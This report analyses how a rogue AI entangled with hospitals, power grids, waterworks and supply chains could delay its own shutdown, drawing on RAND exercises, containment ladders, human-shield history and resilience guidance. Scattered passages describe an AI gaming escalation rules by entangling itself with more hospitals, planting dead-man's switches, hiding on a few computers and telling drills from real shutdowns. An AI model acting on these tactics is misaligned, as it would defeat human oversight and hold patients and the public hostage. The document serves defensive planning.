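The hours in the table are rough estimates for the most vulnerable people. They are counted from when the computers stop for hospitals, and from when the electricity, water or deliveries stop for the other services. Those services may never stop if people take over by hand in time. The other columns combine observed cases with estimates, as marked. The observed cases may be better than average because companies are more willing to talk about a successful recovery.

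| Service | Hours until serious harm (estimates) | Manual capacity | Time to replace the control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1–24 | 75–83% of usual patient numbers in the first week (observed in US attacks) | About 24 days or more on average (observed) |
| Power | 2–48, sooner in extreme cold or for people on home ventilators | Supply restored within about six hours and then run by hand for months (observed in Ukraine); restart from nothing possible but slower (operators' own judgement) | Months (observed in Ukraine) |
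| Water | 24–72 if pumps stop; 100–250 if disinfection fails unnoticed | Full supply at a small city's plant (observed); perhaps half or more in a large city (estimate) | Days to weeks for a few sites; months for a large network (estimates) |
| Deliveries | 24–72 for blood and urgent medicines; 150–500 for most food and other medicines | About 80% of normal volume (Maersk's own figure) | 10 days at Maersk; about 3 weeks at United Natural Foods (observed) |

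## Whether authorities would accept the harm of a shutdown

Officials could have a good estimate of how many people a shutdown would kill and still be unable to bring themselves to order it. No government has faced that choice over a rogue AI. The closest evidence comes from crisis exercises and from wars in which one side used civilians to protect its forces.

### Rehearsing the decision

The committee exercise that Smith and colleagues describe is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. RAND published the results that October. The players acted as members of the US National Security Council and had two hours and no preparation.

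In the first round, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attacks on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

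In all four runs, the players doubted that the government could carry out a broad shutdown of the affected machines. They preferred to shut down only the most dangerous ones but didn't know which those were. With no better guide, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but it names whole industries, such as energy and health care, which they could hardly shut down.

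They also disagreed about what to do until they knew who had attacked. They would consider an attack by China an act of war and want to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately, and they couldn't do both. A few measures seemed sensible whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

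The players' fear of further attacks made them more willing to take disruptive preventive action, which counts against the argument that uncertainty protects an AI. Officials seem to have a reason to hurry when they don't know what the AI will do next, but a reason to wait when they don't know what a shutdown would do to patients. The players asked what side effects their emergency measures would have, but they had no estimates to work with.

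An exercise like this is good for finding out what decision-makers would want to know. If four groups of well-informed people can't say what they would unplug, a real committee would probably have the same trouble, at least until somebody prepares a list. The exercise is much weaker evidence of what a real committee would decide. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one run had a single official among its 12 players. None of them would have to answer to a patient's family. The scenario also concerned an AI that was already attacking, and nobody told the players that one of the data centres held the records of nine hospitals, so it tested their response to a threat more than their response to an AI shielded by life-critical systems.

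In a separate exercise in Washington, based on a scenario called AI 2027, the players did order an international shutdown of AI servers. By one player's account, the shutdown took months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped fight the rogue one. Some players in each of RAND's runs worried about losing such help too, and wanted a plan to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis.

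### A ladder of responses

A committee with a list of measures ranked by severity would have options between doing nothing and shutting everything down. Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes and, within each, separates measures against a hostile AI from measures against an accident, such as automated systems that trigger one another faster than people can intervene.

| Class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
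|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, restricted environments, compulsory human checks |
| 1: substantial limits on infrastructure | Closing computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2: widespread infrastructure shutdown | Stopping power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links between them |

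The measures against accidents resemble the automatic halts that stop stock trading when prices plunge. They take effect without anyone's permission, and people can soon reset them. Each escalation against a hostile AI needs approval from a higher authority and stays in force until investigators confirm that the threat is gone. That could take weeks, so the same disconnection would harm a hospital much more if officials believed the AI was hostile.

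Gruetzemacher wants the automatic breakers to disconnect if they malfunction. This suits a trading system, which can stop for an hour with little loss. In a hospital, a faulty breaker would cut off access to medication orders even if there were no rogue AI.

He also proposes moving up a class when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage that the next class of measures would cause. In the RAND scenario, 26 people have died. Closing a data centre that held nine hospitals' records might kill between 4 and 40 people, based on estimates from ransomware attacks, so the rule might allow it. The rule would not allow a winter blackout of several days, which might kill 900 to 2,500 people in a country the size of Spain.

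If officials weigh the harm of a shutdown only against the damage an AI has already done, the AI can exploit this rule by entangling itself with more hospitals. That raises the harm a shutdown would do, and therefore the damage the AI can do before officials respond. Under the same rule, an AI that did no visible damage until it was ready to act would give officials no reason to shut it down before then.

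Gruetzemacher avoids part of this problem in his discussion of Class 2, where he writes that the *threat* must exceed the nearly certain harm of the shutdown. Officials could then count disasters that haven't happened yet, and the 26 deaths would matter mainly as evidence of what the agents might do next. This reading is the better one, and it comes much closer to comparing expected deaths, as in the rule for when waiting is worth the risk. However, officials again need an estimate of the danger. Gruetzemacher would require extremely confident verification before a Class 2 shutdown, but he concedes that officials may not get it quickly, so he would use such measures only as a last resort.

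He also suggests that standing orders may be needed, to take effect if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Such orders would give an AI less reason to cut the government's communications, but a storm or an ordinary network failure might trigger them and cause a catastrophe unless they also required other evidence.

### Vermeer's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines for RAND three proposals that go beyond closing particular data centres. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that a catastrophe is imminent. He considers only what the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

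The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. A pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it would exceed 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

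Even then, the AI might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Power lines are much more exposed, so the pulse could black out hospitals and waterworks while leaving many of the AI's chips intact, with diesel generators to run them. Nobody can find out how well the pulse would work without trying it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

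Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people than a nuclear war, but it is technically harder than it sounds. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The first uses the routing system, through which some 200,000 networks exchange information about where they can deliver data. If all the largest providers withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might restore the routes.

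The second way is to disable the domain name system, the directory that converts a website's name into a numerical address. This is the more practical target because nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. People rely on names far more than software has to, so the shutdown might inconvenience hospital staff more than the AI.

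Finally, crews could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these, along with over 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would still carry some. People would then have to track down the AI and coordinate the search without the internet.

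Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. On a hospital's server, it would presumably take processing power from the hospital's programs too. Another kind, a "hunter/killer" AI, would search for the rogue AI and remove it. It could use whole data centres, while its target would have to steal computing power. But it might need as much freedom as the rogue AI to win, and its owners could then lose control of it too.

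Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though still speculative. They are also the only option of the three that could, in principle, remove an AI from a hospital's computers without stopping the hospital's work. He expects that cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would be better than a pulse if officials know where the AI is running.

### Hostages and human shields

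Armies have long faced enemies who protect themselves with other people's lives. Douillard (2021), in *Human Shields in Contemporary Conflicts*, defines human shields as civilians and other protected people, such as medical staff, whom one side places in front of military targets to deter attacks. He notes that researchers have rarely studied the tactic except as a question of law. Nobody seems to have measured how often it works.

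The conflict in Bosnia is the most useful comparison. In May 1995, after NATO air strikes, Bosnian Serb forces seized UN peacekeepers and observers and chained some of them to military targets. NATO stopped its strikes, so the shield worked at first. But according to NATO (2005), attitudes towards the Bosnian Serbs hardened, especially after the hostage-taking. In July Bosnian Serb forces killed close to 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. NATO began a sustained air campaign on 30 August, which ended on 20 September after the Bosnian Serbs sued for peace, according to the US Air Force's *Operation Deliberate Force*.

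Taking hostages seems to have helped delay a major air campaign by about three months, but it did not prevent the campaign and probably made it more likely in the end. Before the campaign started, the last British peacekeepers had left the exposed town of Goražde, where they could easily have become hostages. Building a fallback for a hospital before shutting down an AI would likewise take people out of danger first. The massacre at Srebrenica shows that other people can suffer from the delay, although the hostages were only one reason outside powers held back.

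Attacks have gone ahead despite human shields in other cases too. In Mosul, Islamic State fighters trapped about 100,000 civilians in their homes by welding doors shut and planting explosives, but the assault on the city continued. In 2003, hundreds of Western activists travelled to Iraq to act as human shields at important sites, but the invasion went ahead. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein placed foreign hostages at dams, refineries and factories. This would be the closest parallel to an AI in a waterworks, but Iraq released the hostages before the bombing started, so nobody knows how much they would have deterred it.

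This record probably makes shields look weaker than they are, because historians can find more evidence of attacks that went ahead than of attacks that commanders quietly called off. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) argues that shields deter attacks more effectively the more civilians are likely to die. It adds that an army which holds its fire may have to fight the target in some other way, at greater risk to its own troops. Technicians who remove an AI one account at a time to spare a hospital take a similar risk, because the slower method gives the AI more time to act.

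Backing down can also encourage others to use the same tactic. Douillard points out that cancelling a strike shows the enemy that shields work. If officials left a rogue AI running because of its links to hospitals, later AI systems could learn from news reports in their training data that the tactic had worked. A committee that considered only the immediate crisis would overlook this risk.

### What the laws of war would allow

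The law can permit an attack on a shielded target, but armies must still follow the rule of proportionality. Chatham House (2018) describes it as a ban on attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given target would justify.

*The Principle of Proportionality* (2023), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies the proportionality rule to cyberattacks, and much of it would also apply to a shutdown. Commanders must count foreseeable indirect harm, such as effects on infrastructure that the target controls. In the ICRC's view, they must also count civilian systems that an attack disables without damaging. They must consider the information reasonably available to them, including technical advice, and take every feasible precaution.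 By this standard, officials should ask hospitals what systems they depend on before closing a data centre.

An attacker still has these duties when the enemy breaks the law by using human shields. Lawyers disagree about whether people who volunteer as shields lose their protection, but involuntary shields keep it. Patients wouldn't have chosen to depend on a rogue AI, so their lives would count in full when authorities weighed the harm of a shutdown.

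The military rule is poorly suited to weighing the benefits of a shutdown. The ICRC says that commanders may not count speculative benefits and should disregard advantages that would appear only in the long term. Shutting down a rogue AI may remove a 2% chance of disaster. In expected deaths, that benefit can far outweigh the harm to patients, but it is hardly a concrete and direct advantage. Officials who applied the military rule unchanged could wait until the disaster had begun.

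The military rule wouldn't bind the authorities in most cases. It governs parties to an armed conflict, and a government that closes a data centre on its own territory in peacetime acts under its own laws. The rule would matter more if a country at war attacked a data centre abroad.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Officials have more reason to hold off on a shutdown if the AI may have copied itself, at least until they know where the other copies are. Killing a gunman who hides behind a hostage ends the danger because he is in one place. If officials close one data centre and patients die as a result, another copy of the AI may carry on elsewhere, and those deaths will have achieved very little.

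On the other hand, a shutdown need not involve any violence and, unlike a bombing, can be reversed. Officials can prepare a hospital for it and switch the service back on once they have removed the AI. This makes some harm easier to accept.

Who gets blamed would also depend on how the AI became entangled with the hospital. Douillard describes how calling civilians human shields can shift responsibility for their deaths to the enemy, which is one reason critics accuse armies of misusing the term. Officials might be able to shift blame to the AI in the same way if it had planted a dead-man's switch, but much less easily if the hospital had bought the AI and the government had approved the purchase. Patients' families would then ask why there was no fallback, and officials might delay the shutdown to avoid that question, so an ordinary contract could protect an AI better than a threat to patients.

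### Who would give the order

The authorities who might act in a shutdown have quite different things to lose. A cloud provider can stop its own machines, a hospital can disconnect from a supplier, and a government can try to compel either of them. Players in the RAND exercise accepted that a targeted shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, including foreign companies. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. A company could therefore delay a shutdown by responding slowly.

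A private owner has a weaker reason to act than the public does. Suppose that closing a data centre would cost its owner $50 million, and that leaving it open carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $10 billion, its expected loss is $10 million, so it would expect to save money by staying open. The same gap arises whenever a disaster would cost far more than the company could pay.

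Owners sometimes accept expensive outages to stop intruders, as United Natural Foods did when it shut down its own systems. But those intruders threatened the company itself. A rogue AI that rents servers under a false name may be a customer who pays on time, so the servers' owner might have less reason to accept an outage.

The same incentives could make a company act too fast. A provider loses no money when a patient misses a dose, unless the family sues. If its managers feared a scandal over the AI more than a hospital outage, they might close the company's building within the hour, even if giving two days' notice would save lives. Hospital managers have the opposite bias, because they are responsible for their own patients and not for what the AI might do to everyone else.

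*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts growing economic and strategic incentives to use advanced AI in work that was then too complex or costly for it. As companies and governments act on those incentives, more of the people who have to approve a shutdown will rely on the AI themselves, which is a reason to expect more of these conflicts.

Governments can weigh the disaster against the harm to patients, but they have reason to hesitate, because reporters could count the deaths a shutdown caused but not the deaths it prevented. Surveys about air strikes give mixed evidence of what voters would accept. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror* describes a 2015 experiment in which 66% of American participants approved of bombing a building that held 20 Taliban leaders and 40 civilians, and notes that support depends on the civilians'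 nationality. In *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians*, Ron, Lavine and Golden found that 75% of their sample opposed such strikes, after excluding 500 early supporters of Donald Trump.

The two results may differ because the first question described a specific benefit. If so, the public might accept a shutdown more readily when officials can say exactly what the AI was about to do, but officials often won't know. Voters may also tolerate the patients' deaths less than those of strangers abroad, since most of the patients would be fellow citizens.

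The public might not wait for the government either. A risk to patients that deters officials from shutting down a data centre might not deter a frightened crowd from attacking it. In two of RAND's runs, players discussed whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some favoured it, while others feared that crowds would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

An AI that had spread abroad would involve several governments, and a shutdown would harm some more than others. A country whose hospitals kept their records in the affected buildings would have good reason to ask for another week before the shutdown, and so would its neighbour to refuse, since it faced the same danger from the AI but no outage. The neighbour might then cut the cables between them, or do something worse. Players in all four runs wanted to set up a private channel to China about rogue AI before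 any crisis, and Vermeer also concludes that countries need to coordinate in advance.

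## Backup, manual operation and isolation

Officials would have less reason to delay closing a data centre if the hospitals that use it could manage without it. In the invented example, a shutdown kills 100 people a day. With no fallback, officials had reason to wait a week unless they put the weekly risk of a disaster that kills a million people above 0.57%. If the hospitals had prepared years ago and needed only three days to start a fallback, an immediate shutdown would kill 300 people. A delay couldn't save more than that, so officials should act at any weekly risk above 0.03%. If the fallback started within an hour, the toll would fall to about four.

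Backups and trained staff shorten the time before a fallback can take over, and isolation can break some of the links between the AI and the service. All of these cost money, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### A spare copy can fail with the original

A "backup" can be either a second copy of the same system, ready to take over if the first breaks, or an independent fallback that does the job in a different way. Maersk's domain controllers were backups only in the first sense, so NotPetya could wipe nearly all of them.

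Suppose each of two servers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If one failure in ten has a cause that hits both, such as a faulty update, they will be down together for more than nine hours a year. An intruder with the administrator's password can take down both.

A backup AI model helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. A grid company that rents a second copy of its scheduling model in another region can keep scheduling after a fire in the first data centre. But if the developer withdraws the model, both copies stop, and if the model has gone rogue, the spare can't be trusted either because it has the same weights. A model from another developer would be a better backup, though it might run in the same cloud or use the same login service, in which case one outage could stop both.

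To check whether a fallback is independent, engineers can list everything that the main system and the fallback each need, including suppliers and staff, and look for items on both lists. The grid company's older scheduling software might fail this check only because it reads a demand forecast that the AI now writes.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts a company's uses of AI by how easily the company could do without them. A use is "substitutable" if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if staff or simpler software could keep the service going at a lower level, and "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative.

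Shelby's central claim is that a fallback is not a control if the company has documented it but not resourced it. Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but it protects them only if they still employ people who can do the job without the AI and who practise doing it. Where a company has let the old process lapse, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the dependence as irreducible, regardless of what the company has recorded in its register.

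In one of Shelby's examples, a financial firm's AI assistant answers customers' questions. The firm is fairly safe while its call centre has enough staff to take over, but the better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to cut those staff. Another firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If it has also scrapped the rules, it has no backup for the model.

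The paper proposes a framework for British finance and contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how common fictional fallbacks are. But its reasoning applies just as well to a grid company, and it matters to officials deciding whether to shut an AI down. If they ask a hospital manager whether the hospital has a fallback, the manager may honestly say yes because there is a written plan. Officials would learn more by asking when staff last used the fallback, for how long, and how many patients they were caring for at the time.

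### Records, spare parts and stocks

*CI Fortify* (2025), a guide from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep and test offline copies of the software, settings and procedures for their vital control systems. It warns that ordinary backups may be unavailable or untrustworthy after an attack. It also recommends that operators be able to rebuild these systems completely, partly because an intruder's sabotage may take effect after the system has been isolated. A dead-man's switch would work this way, and a clean rebuild would remove one hidden in a controller's program.

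The right age for a backup copy depends on the service. A pump controller's program may not change for years, so a copy from before the AI got in is fine, but a hospital can't treat patients from medication orders that are months old. The hospital can restore old, clean software and add recent patient records as plain text or on paper, which are much less likely to carry a hidden program. Somebody still has to check that the AI hasn't altered the doses in those records.

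Spare equipment saves time because a replacement controller may take weeks to arrive. ASD's ACSC advises operators to work out the minimum spares they would need to restore a vital function, and to store them where crews can reach them quickly. Few companies could afford a spare for everything, and large transformers are too expensive to stockpile.

A fallback also lasts only as long as its stocks of fuel, chemicals and medicines. In a wide shutdown, every operator would want the same tankers and repair crews. ASD's ACSC (2026) raises this problem in later guidance written with international partners. Backup arrangements for food are worse. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on their findings.

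### Keeping the skill to work by hand

The central difficulty with manual operation is that a machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the emergencies, for which they no longer get any practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An operator who has watched an AI run a water plant for five years may know how to read the screen but not how the chlorine pump behaves after heavy rain.

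December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or voltage reading or their own senses. Taking part in decisions also helps staff keep their skills, but approving an AI's suggestions does little to prepare them to make the decisions alone, so they need to run the plant without the AI from time to time.

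Manual drills take up many days. If each of a plant's five shifts works by hand one day a quarter, the plant has to schedule 20 drill days a year. The AI should be fully disconnected on those days, because if it is still correcting the dose in the background, the drill doesn't test whether staff can run the plant without it.

Regular drills also make it harder for a rogue AI to recognize a real shutdown. A sudden disconnection would normally warn it that officials were moving against it, but if the plant disconnects every month, the AI can't immediately tell whether it's a drill.

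Drills also make a dead-man's switch harder to hide. If a waterworks disconnects from outside networks for 24 hours, a switch that relies on an hourly outside signal will go off during the drill, while staff are beside the equipment. To avoid this, the AI would have to make the switch wait more than a day without a signal, which would give technicians at least a day to find it after a real shutdown. Drills don't help if the AI has left a program inside the isolated network that keeps sending the signal.

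### Advice on AI in control systems

The December 2025 guidance is the most direct official advice on keeping AI removable. Under it, operators should make sure any process an AI helps run can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They should also record which components contain AI and which others rely on them, and their emergency plans should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

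They should also decide in advance how badly an AI has to perform before they switch to something else, because AI often fails without stopping. Shelby points out that a model whose accuracy is slipping still answers on time and in the right format, so a monitor that checks only whether the system is running won't detect the problem.

CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and agreeing in the contract on the conditions under which the operator can turn the AI features off. A utility that asks before buying can choose another device if the product needs that access.

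The agencies also want logs to distinguish an AI from human users and other machines. If a hospital's AI has its own account, technicians can close that account without locking out the nurses.

All of this is voluntary. The guidance also concerns AI that an operator has chosen to install, so it helps more with ordinary dependence on AI than with a model that breaks in, which wouldn't appear in an inventory of approved AI.

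### Separate networks and one-way links

The later guidance from ASD's ACSC distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A control network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with any other network. Isolation is the ability to disconnect it from other networks and keep operating. Separation has to come first, because staff can't disconnect the office network from the control network if both run through the same switch or server.

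A cheaper method is to divide one physical network into several virtual ones by changing the settings on its switches. The guidance accepts this only as a temporary measure. An intruder who gains control of a switch can change the settings back.

Complete separation is often impractical for a utility with hundreds of scattered sites, which may have to send commands over a telephone company's lines. The guidance recommends treating those lines as hostile and encrypting all traffic with a dedicated device. Encryption makes it very hard for an AI on the telephone network to forge a command. But if officials shut that network down to contain the AI, the utility's own commands stop too, so it still needs crews or local controllers that can run the sites without remote commands.

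Operators may also want to send data out of a plant without letting anything back in. A data diode does this with hardware, typically a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other end. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send anything back. An AI outside the plant can still use its readings to predict which pump will fail next, but it can't operate the pump through that link.

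Many programs wait for the receiver to confirm each message, but a data diode blocks the confirmation. Engineers therefore have to add software on each side of the diode. According to the guidance, a badly installed diode can disrupt operations.

A one-way link stops the AI from controlling plant equipment directly, but the plant still depends on the AI if nobody there can decide when to service a pump without its prediction. The AI could also give bad advice that an operator then follows.

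An independent safety system limits the damage from such advice, but the plant still needs a fallback to keep the water flowing.

### Practising disconnection

The Australian guide says operators should be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and every other network for three months while still providing critical services. It warns that most automated processes that rely on those connections will have to be done by hand, and that less important services may suffer.

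CISA began an American version in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it asks operators to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and an enemy will already have some access to their control networks. It also asks them to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise replacing equipment or switching to manual control. CISA had started its first few assessments of how well particular operators could do this.

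On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed joint guidance with the Australian agency, the FBI and international partners. It recommends that operators first identify their most important customers and decide how much power or water those customers need, then prepare to disconnect in steps. In its example, a fictional electricity company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from within its own buildings. Next it cuts every link between its control systems and its other networks, then the less important links to other control networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice for water utilities, recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan, since one stored on the office network may be unavailable when staff need it.

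These programmes are meant mainly for attacks by foreign states, but a utility that can run for three months without outside networks could also keep running if those networks were shut down to contain an AI. Nobody has yet published results showing how many utilities can do this. According to the Australian guide, some will probably struggle at first. CISA's regional offices, which are important to the American assessments, have lost many staff, though the agency has permission to hire 329 people.

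Electricity companies can also disconnect part of the grid and run it as an island. Suppose a town uses 60 megawatts and has a 40-megawatt gas plant. The company has to cut off at least 20 megawatts of demand, and probably more so that the plant can meet sudden rises in demand. The plant must also hold the frequency steady by itself. Many solar farms can't help, because their electronics follow the frequency of the main grid and switch off without it.

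An island can give its limited power to the hospital and leave other customers without any. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that energy companies can choose between customers in this way, but water systems aren't designed to do so. A water company that can't supply everyone may have to send water to the hospital by tanker.

### Two withdrawals of Claude

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two leading AI models with almost no notice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group that Perez describes as cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order to bar all foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The government was concerned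 about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had accused either model of going rogue.

The US order on Mythos access, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented, applied only to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A cloud provider that couldn't tell a rogue AI's account from a hospital's would have the same problem.

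Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the order. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days, though customers who reached it through other companies' clouds could have to wait longer. It had a new filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a company that used Fable 5 to maintain control software would have needed to test it again.

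Anthropic's two posts mention no harm to hospitals, utilities or other essential services. This is weak evidence that such services can easily do without a leading model, because few organisations can have come to rely on Fable 5 in the three days it had been public. Many users could also replace it within minutes by choosing Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. If the government had lost trust in every Claude model, that backup would have disappeared too.

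The speed of the order is more informative, because a grid company that relied on Fable 5 to schedule the next day's power would have had less than seven hours on a Friday evening to produce that schedule another way. Officials had not given customers time to prepare, and may not have known who depended on the model.

The Pentagon planned a slower removal of Claude, which was already running on the military's classified networks. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic went to court after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth had said the company would continue to serve the department for up to six months during the transition.

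The government called Claude's supplier a security risk but kept using the model because replacing it would take time. Officials allowed six months, though the work may have needed much more or less time. Entanglement with a rogue AI could delay a shutdown in much the same way. The comparison is loose, since officials objected to the company's terms and presumably didn't expect Claude to cause a disaster in the meantime. Hospitals and utilities outside the government could also keep using Claude, so the dispute didn't test whether they could cope without it.

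### A waterworks before and after

The waterworks in this example is invented. It takes water from a river and supplies a town that uses 80 cubic metres an hour. Its tower holds about a day's supply. An AI on the vendor's cloud sets the chlorine dose every five minutes through a permanent connection to the dosing controller. The chlorine monitor sends its readings only to the AI. The vendor deleted the old control program when it installed the system, and the operator who understood that program has since retired.

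If the AI disappeared, the controller would keep adding chlorine at the last rate, say 160 grams an hour, which gives 2 milligrams per litre at the usual flow. If the plant then had to pump 120 cubic metres an hour, the dose would fall to 1.3 milligrams per litre. Rain could make this worse by washing dirt into the river, because dirt uses up chlorine. Staff wouldn't see the problem on their screens, and people could start falling ill within days.

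The staff could stop the plant instead, but the water tower would soon be empty. They could also keep pumping, tell everyone to boil their water, and test samples by hand if the test kit had not expired. If the vendor needed two weeks to write and install a new control program, officials would have a real reason to delay shutting down the AI, though a boil-water notice would prevent much of the harm.

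The company now installs a simple program in the controller that multiplies the measured flow by a target dose. The AI receives the plant's readings through a one-way link and shows its recommended target on a separate screen. An operator decides whether to enter it, and the controller rejects anything outside a safe range. A second chlorine monitor, wired directly to the pumps, stops the plant if the treated water has too much or too little chlorine. Staff then have about a day to find out why before the tower runs out of water.

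The company also keeps a spare controller in a locked cupboard, with a clean copy of the program, and runs the plant without the AI one day a month. The table applies the removal test to each kind of link, and its times are guesses for this invented plant.

| Link to the AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hardware | Closing the vendor's cloud also cuts off the chlorine readings | The plant keeps its own readings |
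| Function | Nobody else can adjust the dose properly for about two weeks | The controller carries on with the last target, and an operator can change it |
| Control | The AI can change the dose at any time | The AI can only give advice, within limits that the controller enforces |
| Dead-man's switch | Staff have no clean program with which to replace an infected one | Staff fit the spare controller in an hour or two |

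If officials shut the AI down now, nobody should be harmed. The operators would lose its advice and might raise the chlorine target from 2 to 2.5 milligrams per litre as a precaution. At a flow of 80 cubic metres an hour, that takes about one extra kilogram of chlorine a day, which costs a few dollars.

The new design still has weaknesses. A rogue AI could recommend a dose near the bottom of the safe range just before a storm, and a tired operator might accept it. The second monitor should then stop the plant before much poorly treated water gets through, if it has been calibrated. If the company drops the monthly drill to save overtime, the test kit may expire again without anyone noticing.

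### What the measures cost

The waterworks gives up very little by using a simpler method, but a large grid company gives up more. If the company spends $10 million a day on fuel and its older scheduling software raises that by 2%, each day on the older software costs an extra $200,000, and twelve practice days a year cost $2.4 million. That is less than 0.1% of its annual fuel bill, but the company also has to maintain the older software and pay people who know how to use it.

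A manager can easily cut these costs because the savings appear this year and the harm may never come. A company that competes on price may also lose business to a rival that has kept no fallback. But Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents may become normal, and that companies and countries which can withstand them could eventually overtake those that adopted AI faster. His argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, and a company that goes bankrupt before then won't benefit. Water and grid companies are often local monopolies whose prices a regulator approves, so the regulator could let them recover the cost from customers and check that the drills take place.

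Isolation is harder for plants that rely on remote staff. One engineer with a laptop may look after dozens of small waterworks, and vendors often repair equipment from another country. Isolation cuts these people off just when the plant may need them. A company can hire more local staff, or keep a connection that works only while someone on site holds a key in a switch. Such a connection is cheap and suits routine repairs, but it doesn't help if officials have shut down the public network.

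Long isolation creates its own risks. The July guidance warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff have to bring files in on memory sticks, which can carry malware. The computers that check the sticks may be out of date too. Outside experts also see less of what is happening inside, which would be a disadvantage if part of the AI were still there.

A plan that looks sound is most likely to fail because of hidden dependencies. A control system may need the office network to check passwords, look up addresses or set its clock. Its backup generator may take commands from a building management system that isolation would cut off. The guidance recommends testing all the vital systems together, because isolating one at a time can miss a dependency they share. Such a test could interrupt the water supply, so the company should run it on a night when demand is low, with the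 tower full and someone beside each pump.

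## Kill switches and the power to use them

Backups and drills make it safer to remove an AI, but somebody still has to be able to remove it. A kill switch is useful against an entangled AI if it stops the AI and leaves the service running, whereas cutting the power to a data centre may stop both.

Perez, a law professor, imagines a misaligned AI that allocates a country's electricity and diverts so much to its own computers that the desalination plants shut down. Officials stop the AI, but the plants take days to recover, and most people have no other drinking water. Something similar happened without any AI in early September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. A kill switch can't restore lost water, so a country in this position also needs a backup water supply.

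### Four places to put a switch

A language model can act only through the tools and passwords that other software gives it. Perez points out that this software is conventional, so people can stop the model from acting by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, no matter what the model writes.

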